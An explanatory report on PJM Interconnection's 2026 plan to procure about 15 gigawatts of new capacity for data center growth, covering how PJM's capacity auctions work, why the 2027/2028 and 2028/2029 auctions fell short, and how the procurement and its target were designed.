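# PJM's 2026 emergency plan to secure 15 gigawatts of new power for data centers

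## How does PJM normally secure enough power?

PJM Interconnection operates the largest electricity grid in the United States and the wholesale markets that serve it. Its territory covers all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, reaching from New Jersey west to Illinois and south to North Carolina. PJM serves more than 67 million people, with 88,417 miles of transmission lines and just under 186,000 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity (McGill, 2026, *PJM Overview*). On April 10, 2026, PJM proposed an emergency effort to secure about 15 gigawatts (15,000 MW) of new supply for data centers. This would be a one-time exception to its usual method. Since 2007, PJM has held an auction for each year's supply and relied on the price to attract builders.

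PJM directs this system but doesn't own it, a role PJM (2024) compares to air traffic control. Utilities and private companies own the lines and the power plants. PJM plans new transmission, but it cannot order anyone to build a power plant, and federal law leaves authority over generating plants to the states. PJM secures power mainly by committing in advance to pay whoever has a plant or will have one by a given date.

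### Energy and capacity

A power plant in PJM can sell both energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity itself, measured in megawatt-hours. A plant running at 100 MW for an hour delivers 100 megawatt-hours. Capacity is a commitment to be able to supply power when the grid needs it. The owner collects the capacity payment even if the plant hardly runs that year.

The usual justification for paying plants to stand ready is the "missing money" problem, which *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) sets out for New Jersey's utility regulator. A grid needs enough plants to cover its worst hours, and some of them are useful in few others. Energy sales alone may not cover the cost of keeping such a plant open, let alone building it. Customers don't ease the problem by using less when power runs short, since most pay retail rates that don't reflect the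 wholesale price at that moment. Capacity payments are supposed to make up the missing revenue.

PJM's member utilities once owned their plants, and each had to show two years ahead that it had enough capacity. In the 1990s several states opened retail supply to competition, and most of the new suppliers owned no plants. PJM started a daily capacity market for them in 1999, but prices stayed near zero, so nobody had a reason to build plants. The present auction replaced that market in 2007.

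No plant works all the time, so PJM credits owners only with accredited capacity (UCAP in PJM's documents), which is a plant's megawatts reduced to reflect how reliably that type of plant performs when supply is tight. For the year beginning June 2028, PJM rated its reference plant, a gas-fired combustion turbine, at 79%, so the owner of 1,000 MW of such turbines could sell 790 MW of capacity.

PJM calculates the ratings with a simulation that compares each type of resource with an imaginary one that never fails. In an example from Lahvis and colleagues, if adding 100 MW of batteries that can discharge for eight hours reduces expected shortages as much as adding 70 MW of perfect capacity would, the batteries' rating is 70%. A year earlier, the rating for the same kind of battery was 62%. Because these ratings change, total accredited capacity can rise or fall even if nobody builds or closes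 anything. Critics of the method include PJM's independent market monitor, the outside firm that polices the markets. It objects that the method lacks transparency and rates whole classes instead of individual plants. E3, a consultancy that PJM hired to review the model, suggested improvements but judged it generally reasonable.

### The base auction, step by step

PJM buys most of its capacity in one main auction, the Base Residual Auction, for each delivery year (the 12 months from June 1). The worked example uses numbers from the July 2026 auction for the 2028/2029 delivery year.

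PJM starts with a forecast of peak demand. It uses statistical models to project each zone's demand from past use, weather patterns and economic growth, then adjusts the result for large changes that local utilities and suppliers report. Those adjustments account for most of the expected data center demand. For 2028/2029, the forecast peak was 165,954 MW, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026).

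The next step turns the peak into a reliability requirement, the accredited capacity PJM calculates it needs. Its standard is that supply should fall short, forcing it to cut customers off, on no more than one day in ten years on average. To find the reserve that meets this standard PJM simulates 40,300 years of operation, using 31 years of historical weather. The answer for 2028/2029 was installed capacity 20% above the peak. Since the fleet's average accreditation was about 78.3%, the conversion runs:

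165,954 MW × 1.20 × 0.783 ≈ 155,900 MW

PJM's unrounded figure was 156,013 MW. The requirement is lower than the peak it has to cover. This is possible because accredited megawatts measure what a little more of each resource would add in the riskiest hours, and the fleet's actual output at the peak can be well above its accredited total.

PJM then draws a demand curve, because the auction has no ordinary buyers whose bids would show what reliability is worth to them. The curve sets the price PJM will pay at each quantity. In the current design, the price stays at its maximum until supply reaches 99% of the requirement, falls to half the maximum at 101.5%, and reaches zero at 106%. The maximum depends on the estimated cost of building the reference plant, minus part of what that plant would earn from energy. An earlier market used a fixed quantity instead of a sloped curve. When the Federal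 Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM's markets, accepted the sloped curve in 2006, it expected steadier prices and therefore cheaper financing for new plants.

Sellers submit offers stating the lowest price at which they will take on the commitment for a year. Nearly all existing plants must submit offers, so that owners cannot create a shortage by holding some back. Sellers large enough to move the price face limits on how much they can ask. Customers can also sell capacity by agreeing to cut their power use on request, which is called demand response, but they are not required to.

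PJM accepts offers from the lowest price up until the accepted supply meets the demand curve. The price at that point is the clearing price, and every accepted seller receives it, even those that offered to sell for much less. The price can be higher in areas where power lines cannot carry in enough power.

Economists have argued about this single price for decades. Its defenders point out that a seller has no reason to ask for more than its plant needs, because a low offer does not lower the payment. If PJM paid each seller its own bid, sellers would try to guess the clearing price and bid just under it. But when the single price is high enough to attract one new plant, every old plant receives it too. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that Lahvis and colleagues cite, calculated that only 7% of a projected $163 billion in capacity payments through 2033 would support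 new supply. For the emergency plan's central purchase, PJM proposes to pay sellers what they bid.

Capacity prices are quoted in dollars per megawatt of accredited capacity per day ($/MW-day). A price of $325/MW-day is about $118,600 per megawatt a year (325 × 365). At that price, the owner of the 1,000 MW of gas turbines, with 790 MW to sell, would collect about $94 million a year, plus anything earned from selling energy.

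Both the commitment and the price last one year. An owner who fails to perform in a declared emergency pays a penalty, and PJM holds smaller follow-up auctions to adjust for changes in the forecast or in supply. This works well enough for existing plants, whose owners mainly need to know whether staying open another year is worthwhile. But the developer of a new plant must recover its cost over decades while knowing the capacity price for only one year. This uncertainty mattered less when demand grew slowly and plants could be built quickly.

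PJM normally holds the auction about three years before the delivery year, which used to leave time for construction. Disputes over the rules delayed several auctions, and the lead time is still shorter than that. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts it at roughly 23 months for the July auction. The auction for 2029/2030 is due in December 2026, but Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reported in November that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor had asked PJM to postpone it. PJM plans to return to the three-year lead in May 2027.

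### The price cap and floor

Since 2025 the auction has also had a temporary price cap and floor. The clearing price had jumped from $28.92/MW-day for 2024/2025 to $269.92 for 2025/2026, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed a complaint with FERC alleging that the market was producing unjust and unreasonable rates. A settlement, which FERC accepted in April 2025, set a cap of about $325/MW-day and a floor of about $175 for the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 delivery years. In February 2026 PJM asked to extend both limits for two more delivery years, and FERC agreed in April.

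PJM accepts every offer below the floor and rejects every offer above the cap. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) lists a cap of $337.83/MW-day and a floor of $181.91/MW-day for 2029/2030. The cap rose from $325 because the accreditation rating of the reference gas turbine fell from 79% to 76%. PJM calculates the cap by dividing the installed-capacity cap, which is still $256.75/MW-day, by that rating.

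All three auctions held under the cap have cleared at it, so the cap has set the price. Whether that does harm depends on how much new supply a higher price would have brought. PJM concedes in its auction report that a cap below the normal demand curve can reduce investment. The Brattle Group, PJM's consultant, estimated what a new gas plant would need from the capacity market in 2028, after its energy earnings, at anywhere from under $200/MW-day to more than $500. The cap would cover the low estimates but fall well short of the high ones. Supporters of the cap reply that permits, grid connections and turbine deliveries are holding up new plants, and that a higher price would mostly enrich the owners of old ones. Pennsylvania estimates that the cap will save customers about $45 billion over the four years. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar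 Extension* (2026), FERC found that the limits would protect customers and still let PJM signal a need for more supply.

### Who makes the rules, and who gets the bill

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. FERC regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission, including PJM's markets. The states have authority over power plants, local wires and retail sales, and each state's utility commission regulates retail rates.

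Section 205 of the act requires PJM to file any change in its wholesale rates or market rules with FERC, normally at least 60 days before the change takes effect. FERC can reject a proposal it does not find just and reasonable, but if it fails to act within the notice period, the change takes effect. The February request to extend the price cap was such a filing, and the central purchase in the emergency plan also needs one.

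A household gets its power through an electric distributor, which owns the local wires, and a load-serving entity, which buys wholesale power for retail customers. PJM charges the load-serving entity the capacity price for its share of demand. In some places, one utility does both jobs and also owns power plants. In New Jersey, customers may choose a competing supplier as their load-serving entity. Customers who don't choose one receive a default service through the distributor, which obtains the power from suppliers in a state-supervised auction.

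This chain limits what PJM can do about data centers. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Design Working Paper* (2026) says that PJM cannot charge particular users. It can assign a cost to a zone or a distributor, but the states have to decide how to split that cost between a data center and nearby households.

States cannot buy capacity on whatever terms they like. New Jersey tried in 2011, ordering its distributors to sign 15-year contracts for 2,000 MW from new plants. The developers had to sell in PJM's auction. If the auction price was below a fixed price, the distributors' customers would pay the difference, and if it was above, they would receive it. PJM's own central purchase would also use this arrangement, called a contract for differences. Federal courts struck down New Jersey's program because it set a wholesale price, which only FERC may do, and in 2016 the Supreme Court rejected a similar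 Maryland program in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*. The Court left states free to support new plants so long as the money does not depend on selling in the auction. Lahvis and colleagues say it is still unclear how far that freedom goes.

### Utilities that supply themselves

Under an option called the Fixed Resource Requirement, a utility can stay out of the base auction and cover its customers' needs with plants it owns or has under contract. It must cover all the demand in the area concerned, so the option suits utilities with a retail monopoly and is effectively closed in states like New Jersey, where customers choose their supplier. PJM subtracts these utilities' needs from the amount it sets out to buy. For 2028/2029, utilities using the option committed 10,864 MW, about 7% of the total PJM secured.

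The group changes over time. Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, left the auction for 2022/2023, when FERC's rules could have priced state-subsidized clean energy out of the auction. Its zone returned for 2025/2026.

PJM's working paper excludes demand growth in self-supplying areas from the emergency purchase because the utilities there have already committed to meeting their own needs. Many other utilities own power plants but offer them into the base auction and use the revenue to offset what they pay for capacity there. Their zones remain in the plan.

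## Why did PJM fall short of its supply target?

PJM ran short because demand from data centers grew faster than developers could build power plants, and the closure of older plants had already used up the region's spare capacity. Two base auctions in a row fell short of the reliability requirement, in December 2025 for 2027/2028 and in July 2026 for 2028/2029. Before these auctions, PJM had never failed to secure enough capacity for the region as a whole.

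### The two auctions

PJM needed 152,400 MW of accredited capacity for 2027/2028. The auction secured 134,478 MW, and self-supplying utilities committed another 11,299 MW. This left a gap of 6,623 MW, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). The price rose to the cap. New plants supplied 351 MW and upgrades 424 MW, together less than 1% of what the auction bought.

The requirement rose by 6,295 MW in one year, almost as much as the eventual shortfall, while the capacity bought at auction rose by only 371 MW. About 4,800 MW of the increase in the requirement came from a higher demand forecast, which PJM attributes mainly to large loads. Most of the rest came from a higher reserve target, which PJM raised from 19.1% to 20% of peak demand.

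The July 2026 auction secured about 3,700 MW more than December's, but the gap between supply and the requirement grew to 6,831 MW. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW. PJM attributes the increase in supply mainly to higher accreditation ratings and to fewer plants staying out of the auction. Higher ratings do little to close the gap because PJM also measures the requirement in accredited megawatts, and they raised that requirement by about 2,300 MW. Coal plants offered 3,541 MW less than in December, mostly because their owners plan to close them.

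| | 2027/2028 | 2028/2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Auction held | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Reliability requirement | 152,400 MW | 156,013 MW |
| Total secured, including self-supply | 145,777 MW | 149,182 MW |
| Shortfall | 6,623 MW | 6,831 MW |
| Reserve margin (target 20%) | 14.8% | 14.7% |
| Clearing price, at the cap | $333.44/MW-day | $325.00/MW-day |
| PJM's estimate of the price without a cap | $529.80/MW-day | $554.72/MW-day |
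| New plants | 351 MW | 317 MW |
| Upgrades | 424 MW | 208 MW |

PJM sometimes gives the first shortfall as 6,517 MW, because it subtracts 106.5 MW of demand from customers who had agreed to use less when prices rise. The 14.4% reserve margin it quotes for both years leaves out the self-supplying utilities.

### What a shortfall means physically

A shortfall raises the probability of blackouts, but it does not mean that PJM has scheduled one or that one will happen in June 2027. The installed capacity PJM has secured for 2028/2029 exceeds the forecast peak by 14.7%, or roughly 24,000 MW, compared with a target of about 33,000 MW.

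PJM needs that cushion because some plants are broken at any given time, severe cold can disable many at once, and demand can exceed the forecast. With a thinner cushion, fewer or smaller problems can exhaust supply, so shortages are expected more often than PJM's standard of one day in ten years. PJM describes the result as "slimmer reserves and greater level of risk." The actual risk will also depend on how many of the expected data centers are running by then.

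If supply ran out, PJM would order local utilities to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. In *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, PJM's chief economist points out that electricity flows according to physics, not contracts (Graf, 2026). Customers therefore share the cuts whether or not someone arranged supply for them in advance. A data center that connects without new supply raises the risk for its neighbors too, unless PJM and the local utility can cut it off first.

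### Demand grew faster than before

PJM's rules require an investigation when an auction misses the reserve target by more than one percentage point. The result, PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), names data center growth as the main cause.

PJM's January 2024 forecast showed demand growing at three times the historical rate. Its 2026 forecast showed the summer peak rising from 156 GW that year to 183 GW in 2030. PJM has attributed about 30 of the 32 GW of peak growth it expects between 2024 and 2030 to data centers. The growth began in northern Virginia and has since spread across PJM's territory.

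Data centers also use power steadily (PJM classifies more than 90% of their demand as continuous), so they add to the load on winter mornings as well as summer afternoons. Solar panels produce little at dawn in winter, and PJM now expects winter peaks to grow faster than summer ones.

PJM's market monitor recalculated past auctions without data center demand to measure its effect. Lahvis and colleagues report that including the large loads raised revenue from the 2027/2028 auction by 65.5% but the capacity it secured by only 1.0%. Most of the extra money went to plants that would have sold capacity anyway. After the July auction, the monitor told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of capacity charges in the last four auctions. The calculation counts both existing and forecast data centers, so it includes the effect of projects that may never be built.

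### The old surplus was gone

Earlier in the 2020s, PJM had more capacity than it needed. For 2020/2021, it secured a reserve margin of 23.3% against a target of 15.5%. Prices were low, as expected in a surplus, so owners had little reason to keep old plants open.

Between 2011 and 2023, owners closed about 54 GW of generation in PJM's territory, roughly the size of New York's grid. Many were coal plants facing environmental rules and competition from cheap natural gas. Developers built new gas plants in their place, and demand was nearly flat, so reserves held up. PJM argues that the closures made economic sense at the time, but they left little spare capacity when demand forecasts jumped in 2024.

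A change in how PJM counts supply removed some of the remaining surplus. PJM adopted its current accreditation method for 2025/2026, and the method and related rule changes cut the supply it could count by about 2,600 MW. PJM says the new method is more accurate and that using it earlier might have revealed the approaching shortage sooner.

### Plants waited years to connect

A developer cannot connect a power plant until PJM has studied its effect on the grid and identified any upgrades needed. PJM used to study requests one by one in the order they arrived. In the late 2010s requests surged, many of them speculative, and PJM had to repeat studies as the list changed. Lahvis and colleagues cite research that found new gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to connection agreement.

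PJM now studies projects in groups and requires larger deposits from developers as their projects advance. It expects to process new applications in one to two years. The first group in the transition to this system had 84 projects totaling 14,375 MW when PJM finished studying it.

PJM argues that its queue is no longer the main obstacle. About 57 GW of projects have completed its studies and have received or signed connection agreements, but developers have not finished building them. Since 2020, developers have also canceled agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. If the 57 GW has a similar mix to the next group in the queue, where solar is the largest category, its accredited capacity would be well below 57 GW.

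PJM has an interest in this conclusion because it runs the queue. Based on PJM's own dates, a plant due to open by June 2027 probably had to enter the queue between 2015 and 2021, under the old system. The reforms may have cleared the backlog for later plants, but the old delays still limited which plants could compete in December 2025.

Local opposition holds up projects after PJM approves them. Permitting made up 29% of the reasons developers gave for changing construction milestones between 2023 and 2025. PJM also cites a finding by Columbia University's Sabin Center that at least 30% of large wind and solar projects fail while developers seek a site and local approval.

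### Construction takes longer than the auction allows

PJM says a very large data center can begin drawing power within 12 to 18 months. Graf estimates two to three years for a data center, but four to six years or more for a new power plant.

Slow equipment deliveries are a large part of the delay. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect plants to the grid used to arrive about 18 months after an order and now take nearly three to four years. Lahvis and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide turbine orders reached 110 GW at the end of 2025, when manufacturers could make only 60 to 70 GW. Manufacturers plan to expand, but cautiously, because they built too many factories in past booms.

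PJM now estimates that its reference gas turbine plant takes 44 months to develop, up from 24. It held the December auction about 18 months before the delivery year, so a developer who waited for that auction's price before deciding to build such a plant could not have finished it in time. Even the normal three-year lead would have been too short.

### Did capped, one-year prices discourage building?

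The price cap, which PJM also lists among the causes, had a small direct effect on the two auctions. In December, PJM rejected 810 MW of offers because they were above the cap. In its simulation without the cap, the auction secured about 800 MW more, enough to close roughly 12% of the gap. In July, removing the cap would have added 77 MW, about 1% of the gap.

That extra capacity would have been expensive, because every accepted seller receives the clearing price. The auction's total cost rose by $9.9 billion in the December simulation and would have risen by $13.3 billion in July. The December increase was more than $12 million for each extra megawatt, for a single year. By recent estimates, building a new gas plant costs $2 million to $3 million per megawatt.

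PJM acknowledges that these simulations use the offers sellers actually made, and that sellers might have acted differently without a cap. The results leave out any developer who made no offer because of the cap. PJM also says the cap was sometimes below the price of capacity in neighboring regions, which gave owners a reason to sell there instead.

Still, the cap came too late to explain the lack of new plants for 2027/2028. FERC accepted it in April 2025, and developers would have had to commit to those plants years earlier. PJM says they decided based on 2021 price conditions. The auction held that year cleared at $50/MW-day for most of the region. Low prices during a surplus may well have discouraged building, but the prices weren't low because of a cap.

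The cap could do more harm to plants that would open around 2030. For the 2028/2029 auction, PJM estimated that a new gas turbine would need $663/MW-day in its first year, before counting its energy revenue. Lahvis and colleagues note that the construction costs behind that estimate are already out of date. The Brattle Group calculated what a developer would need if today's high construction costs later fell. Cheaper competitors would then pull capacity prices down, so the developer would have to recover more of the plant's cost while prices were still high. Brattle's estimates ranged from $633 to $3,040/MW-day, all far above the cap.

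That calculation also shows why one year of high prices may not persuade a developer to build. The developer has to guess how many data centers and rival plants will open, and whether regulators will change the rules again. New plants are especially exposed to these risks. Of the capacity that cleared in the three auctions through December 2025 but was not yet operating, 96% depended mainly on market revenue. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that one-year price signals alone cannot attract the investment PJM needs.

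Graf calls the political side of this problem a "credibility trap." High capacity prices are supposed to attract builders, but most customers have no long-term contracts to protect them, so their bills rise at once. Politicians then step in to limit prices. Investors expect this and give the high price less weight, so they build less and the shortage continues. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research made a similar point to Utility Dive after the July auction, warning of an "intervention doom loop."

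Pennsylvania's consumer advocate rejects PJM's account. In a presentation for that office, *Revisiting Root Causes and Their Implications*, Felder and El Atieh (2026) argue that the shortage comes from connecting data centers faster than the grid can serve them, not from price caps or a lack of long-term contracts. They say PJM has not shown that higher prices would bring enough new supply. Utilities have traditionally handled this kind of problem by making new customers wait or accept interruptions. Data centers can also contract with new plants at any price, since the cap applies only to the auction.

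The power producers' trade group, the Electric Power Supply Association, lends some support to this view. In a press release that Utility Dive quoted, it said its industry had responded to the 2024 price jump with "tens of gigawatts of generation projects" but faced barriers to building them. It asked for faster permits and connections, and more certainty for investors.

Pennsylvania estimates that the cap saved customers about $18 billion in its first two auctions, while the market monitor estimates $13.1 billion, according to Utility Dive. Lahvis and colleagues favor keeping the cap for now because other barriers prevent a quick response to higher prices. They see political intervention as both a cause of that problem and a reasonable reaction to it.

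The evidence supports the cap's defenders on the two shortfalls so far. Their case is less clear for later years, when developers will have had time to respond to prices. Lahvis and colleagues think new plants may need longer commitments, but warn that these would shift investment risk from developers to customers. Existing households could have to pay for plants built to serve data centers that never arrive.

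## Where did the April plan and its 15 GW target come from?

The April plan grew out of two documents from January 16, 2026, a month after the first auction shortfall. In one, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states urged PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants. In the other, PJM's board told its staff to design a special purchase of new capacity. PJM calculated the 15 GW target in April from the growth it expected in data center demand, not from the size of the auction shortfall.

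### What the White House and the governors asked for

The governors signed a nonbinding Statement of Principles with the secretaries of energy and the interior, who lead the White House's National Energy Dominance Council. They signed it on January 15, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*, and it was announced at a White House event the next day. PJM was not invited to the event and reportedly had no part in drafting the proposal, according to *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin.

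The signatories mainly asked for an auction for new capacity, starting by September 2026, that would give winners 15 years of price certainty instead of the usual one year. They wanted PJM to file the necessary rules with FERC quickly and saw no need for further consultation, according to *US Data Center Demand* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The signatories wanted data centers to pay for the new capacity. They asked PJM to charge load-serving entities whose new data centers had neither obtained new capacity nor agreed to accept power cuts. Any remaining cost would go to load-serving entities that were still short of capacity. Because PJM cannot bill data centers directly, the governors promised to use their authority to get state utility commissions to pass the cost on to the data centers. In a letter of May 5, PJM's chief executive reminded the governors of that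 promise and warned that without state action the cost could fall on other customers (Mills, 2026).

The US Department of Energy's fact sheet *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) described the deal in stronger terms, saying data centers would pay for new plants "whether they show up and use the power or not." Under the statement's provision for remaining costs, however, other customers might still pay some of the bill.

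The department also spoke of building more than $15 billion of power plants, a figure unrelated to the later 15 GW target. At recent gas plant costs of $2 billion to $3 billion per gigawatt, $15 billion would pay for about 5 to 7.5 GW.

The signatories also asked PJM to extend the auction's price cap and floor for two years, which it later did, and to include new data centers in its forecasts only if they had made firm financial commitments. They wanted PJM to finish grid connection studies within 150 days and to reform the capacity market before the May 2027 auction.

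The governors disagreed with the administration on some points. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro complained that PJM had been "too damn slow" to connect new plants. Maryland's Wes Moore wanted solar, wind and nuclear power as well as the fossil fuels the administration favored.

### The board's six decisions

PJM's board had spent months considering how to connect large loads, and its own letter concluded that work. Mills (2026), in *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path*, set out six decisions:

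1. PJM would improve its demand forecasts, partly by letting state commissions review large-load projections and by asking utilities to identify duplicate requests for the same project.
2. Data centers could volunteer to bring new power plants of their own. Some large plants with state support could use a faster grid connection process, designed to take ten months.
3. Large loads without new supply could still connect but would face cuts before PJM turned to demand response. The board called this "connect and manage."
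4. PJM staff would start work immediately on a backstop procurement.
5. Staff would review whether PJM's markets still gave investors enough reason to build.
6. PJM's members would have until January 30 to comment on extending the price cap and floor.

The board chose not to restrict data center connections. In its press release, PJM (2026) quoted Mills as saying, "This is not a yes/no to data centers."

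PJM's rules already provided for a backstop auction, as Carroll and Croop (2026) explained to PJM's members in *Discussion Around Goals, Principles and Elements of a Reliability Backstop Procurement*. If one auction falls short, PJM investigates, and if three in a row fall short, it can seek long-term supply. Only one had fallen short by January 2026, so under this rule PJM would have had to wait at least for the results of the 2029/2030 auction, now due in December 2026.

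The board told staff to speed this up. It also told them to design the purchase, because the existing rules lacked detail. It wanted PJM to buy enough to meet the region's full reliability requirement, and it asked staff to consider ideas from a coalition that included Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the power producers Constellation and Talen. But the board did not want PJM to become a permanent buyer of long-term capacity, so it described the purchase as a transitional measure.

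Both January documents proposed buying new capacity early. The governors wanted an auction by September without more consultation, while the board set no date and asked PJM's members to help design the purchase.

### How the design changed before April

PJM held seven days of workshops between February 6 and March 5. At the first, Tribulski (*Next Steps*, 2026) presented a timetable that met the governors' deadline, with a FERC filing in May and the purchase in September. The design changed considerably over the next two months.

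| | February 18 | March 5 | April 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the quantity | Preferably the buyers | PJM, subject to changes by buyers | PJM at first, then electric distributors |
| How to obtain supply | PJM buys it | PJM buys it | Private contracts first, then PJM buys the rest |
| Start of PJM's purchase | September 2026 | September 2026 | March 2027 |
| Supply online by | 2030/2031 for a first stage, 2032/2033 or later for a second | Undecided, possibly 2030 | June 1, 2031 |

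In February, PJM strongly preferred to let buyers decide how much to purchase because forecasts of data center demand were so uncertain. But it doubted that private contracts would be enough. It did not know who the buyers would be or whether they could guarantee payment, and it expected buyers and sellers to have trouble agreeing on terms.

By March 5, PJM had decided to calculate the purchase quantity itself and let buyers substitute their own figures. Carroll (2026), in *Reliability Backstop Procurement Stakeholder Survey Summary & Status Update*, explained that buying only for firm data center projects might not relieve the shortage. Buying enough to meet PJM's usual reliability standard, however, could leave customers with too much capacity if some data centers did not materialize.

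The Joint Consumer Advocates (2026), a group of six state offices and organizations that represent utility customers, objected to the change. They wanted data centers to submit binding bids to show how much capacity they were willing to pay for. The advocates pointed out that seven technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had just signed a White House pledge to pay the full cost of new supply for their data centers. They warned that if PJM set the quantity administratively, the purchase could be delayed past September.

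PJM then took a five-week break from the workshops to write its plan, according to the newsletter of Advanced Energy United (2026), an industry association. Meanwhile, PJM had to choose how to consult its members. At a March 25 meeting, Anders (2026) listed eight options in *Reliability Backstop Procurement Post-hiatus Stakeholder Process* and laid out a schedule for a shortened version of PJM's "Critical Issue Fast Path." In this process, members can propose alternatives to PJM's plan and vote on them, but the board decides what to file with FERC.

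The board formally opened the process on April 8. The letter from Mills (2026) scheduled PJM's presentation for April 16 and 17, a members' vote for May 27 and a FERC filing for early June. Mills also wrote that the board looked forward to carrying out the procurement "later this year." Two days later, however, PJM proposed opening its central purchase in March 2027.

FERC's chair, Laura Swett, criticized the delay in April, saying she was "perplexed." She argued that the longer timeline did not reflect the full urgency of the problem, according to E&E News' *In pivotal move, PJM puts new power market designs on the table*.

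### The plan in outline

PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path*, the proposal released on April 10, divides the effort into two phases. From September 2026 to March 2027, PJM and the consultancy Charles River Associates would introduce data centers and other large loads to developers of new supply. The two sides would then negotiate their own contracts. In March 2027, PJM would open a central purchase, lasting four to six months, to cover any remaining shortfall. Sellers could offer commitments of 2 to 15 years.

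PJM put private contracts first because both power producers and large customers said direct deals would let them share risks and costs more efficiently. It had no direct experience of such contracts, so it followed outside advice in allowing six months for negotiations. The plan kept the governors' September date only as the start of the matching period.

New supply and any necessary grid upgrades would have to be online by June 1, 2031, four years after the start of 2027/2028, the first delivery year with a shortfall. PJM would finish choosing projects between July and September 2027 if it stayed on schedule. The plan could help with the 2027/2028 shortage only if some projects opened much earlier than required.

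In an accompanying paper, PJM's *Problem/Opportunity Statement* (2026), staff cited both the board's instructions and the Statement of Principles as reasons for the plan.

### How PJM calculated the target

PJM's proposal gives the target as about 15 GW. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Design* (2026), a set of slides for the April 16 meeting, gives the exact figure.

PJM started with its 2026 demand forecast, which lists how much demand it has added in each zone for large new users. It took the additions for summer 2029 and subtracted those for summer 2026:

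large-load additions for 2029 − large-load additions for 2026 = 14,862.3 MW

Subtracting the large loads that PJM already expected to be drawing power in summer 2026 leaves three years of growth. PJM also excluded the self-supplying utilities.

| Zone | Initial target (MW) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mainly Virginia) | 4,866.0 | 33% |
| American Electric Power (Ohio only) | 3,322.3 | 22% |
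| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 2,619.0 | 18% |
| PPL (Pennsylvania) | 1,687.0 | 11% |
| All other zones | 2,368.0 | 16% |
| Total | 14,862.3 | 100% |

Four zones account for 84% of the target, while several others, including those around Pittsburgh and Washington, have a target of zero. In Dominion's zone, the largest part, 2,273.9 MW, belongs to the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, a customer-owned utility. The area Dominion itself serves has 1,496 MW.

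PJM set the target at one megawatt of accredited capacity for each megawatt of growth in peak demand. In the July auction, it needed slightly less, about 0.94 MW for each megawatt of peak demand. At that ratio, the growth would require about 14,000 MW of accredited capacity. If gas turbines accredited at 79% of their full capacity met the whole target, developers would have to build about 18,800 MW of them.

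### What the target does not measure

The 15 GW target is more than twice the auction shortfall, which was about 6.6 GW when PJM released the plan. Unlike the shortfall, the target counts only growth in large loads and does not account for plants that open or close in the meantime.

The two figures also overlap, so adding them would count some demand twice. Data centers due to start between summer 2026 and summer 2027 were already part of the demand forecast for the 2027/2028 auction. In February, PJM had asked its members whether the purchase should include demand from auctions it had already held, and its April calculation included that demand.

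PJM also departed from the board's January instruction to buy for the full reliability requirement by counting only large loads. In July the board instead tied the target to the auction shortfall, in a letter by its new chair (Conboy, 2026, *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path*).

PJM projects that the region could be short by 50 to 60 GW within the next decade, mostly because of large loads but also because ordinary demand is growing. The April target would cover between a quarter and a third of that shortfall. PJM said it did not consider the procurement a long-term fix.

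PJM still needed FERC's approval, and it could buy less than the 15 GW target if too few suitable projects came forward. The target was also a starting point for electric distributors to revise.

### How utilities could change it, and why it stopped at 2029

Each distributor would set a final figure for its area after consulting its load-serving entities, large customers and state commission. It could lower PJM's figure if data centers had signed contracts for new supply, were willing to accept power cuts during a shortage, or seemed unlikely to need the power. It could raise the figure to account for projects missing from PJM's forecast or for growth in ordinary demand.

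PJM illustrated this with three distributors whose initial targets were 1,000, 1,000 and 8,000 MW. One kept its target, another added 1,000 MW and the largest cut 3,000 MW, so the combined target fell from 10,000 to 8,000 MW.

Distributors would have reasons to avoid requesting either too much or too little power. PJM would split the cost by each distributor's share of the final target, so a larger request would mean a larger bill. But PJM had warned in February that if an area declined to buy and its data centers connected without new supply, PJM would consider this when deciding where to cut demand in a shortage.

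PJM counted demand growth only through summer 2029 because it considered the large-load forecast for that year firmer than those for later years. This reduces the risk of buying capacity for data centers that never open. But new supply could arrive as late as June 2031, and if demand grows as forecast, the region will need more than the target by the time the last plants open.

### Was it an "emergency auction"?

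The federal government promoted the idea as an emergency auction in the US Department of Energy's January press release, *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026). CBS News called it an "emergency capacity auction," and E&E News later described PJM's plan as a "one-time emergency reliability auction." In April, PJM itself called the plan "a one-time, transitional procurement."

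"Emergency" fairly describes PJM's decision to act after one auction fell short instead of waiting for three. But grid operators also use the word for days when supply runs so low that they may have to cut customers off. The procurement offers little help with that kind of emergency in the next few years, because developers have until 2031 to finish their projects.

"Auction" is a less accurate name for the plan, which begins with private negotiations. Even the central purchase, the plan's second phase, would work more like a competitive tender. PJM would first reject projects that seemed unlikely to open on time, then choose the cheapest of the rest and pay each seller the price it offered. In an April 17 request for information from possible buyers and sellers, PJM (2026) said it would hold this phase only "to the extent required," so it would buy nothing if private contracts and data centers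 willing to accept power cuts covered the whole target.

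## How has the plan changed since April?

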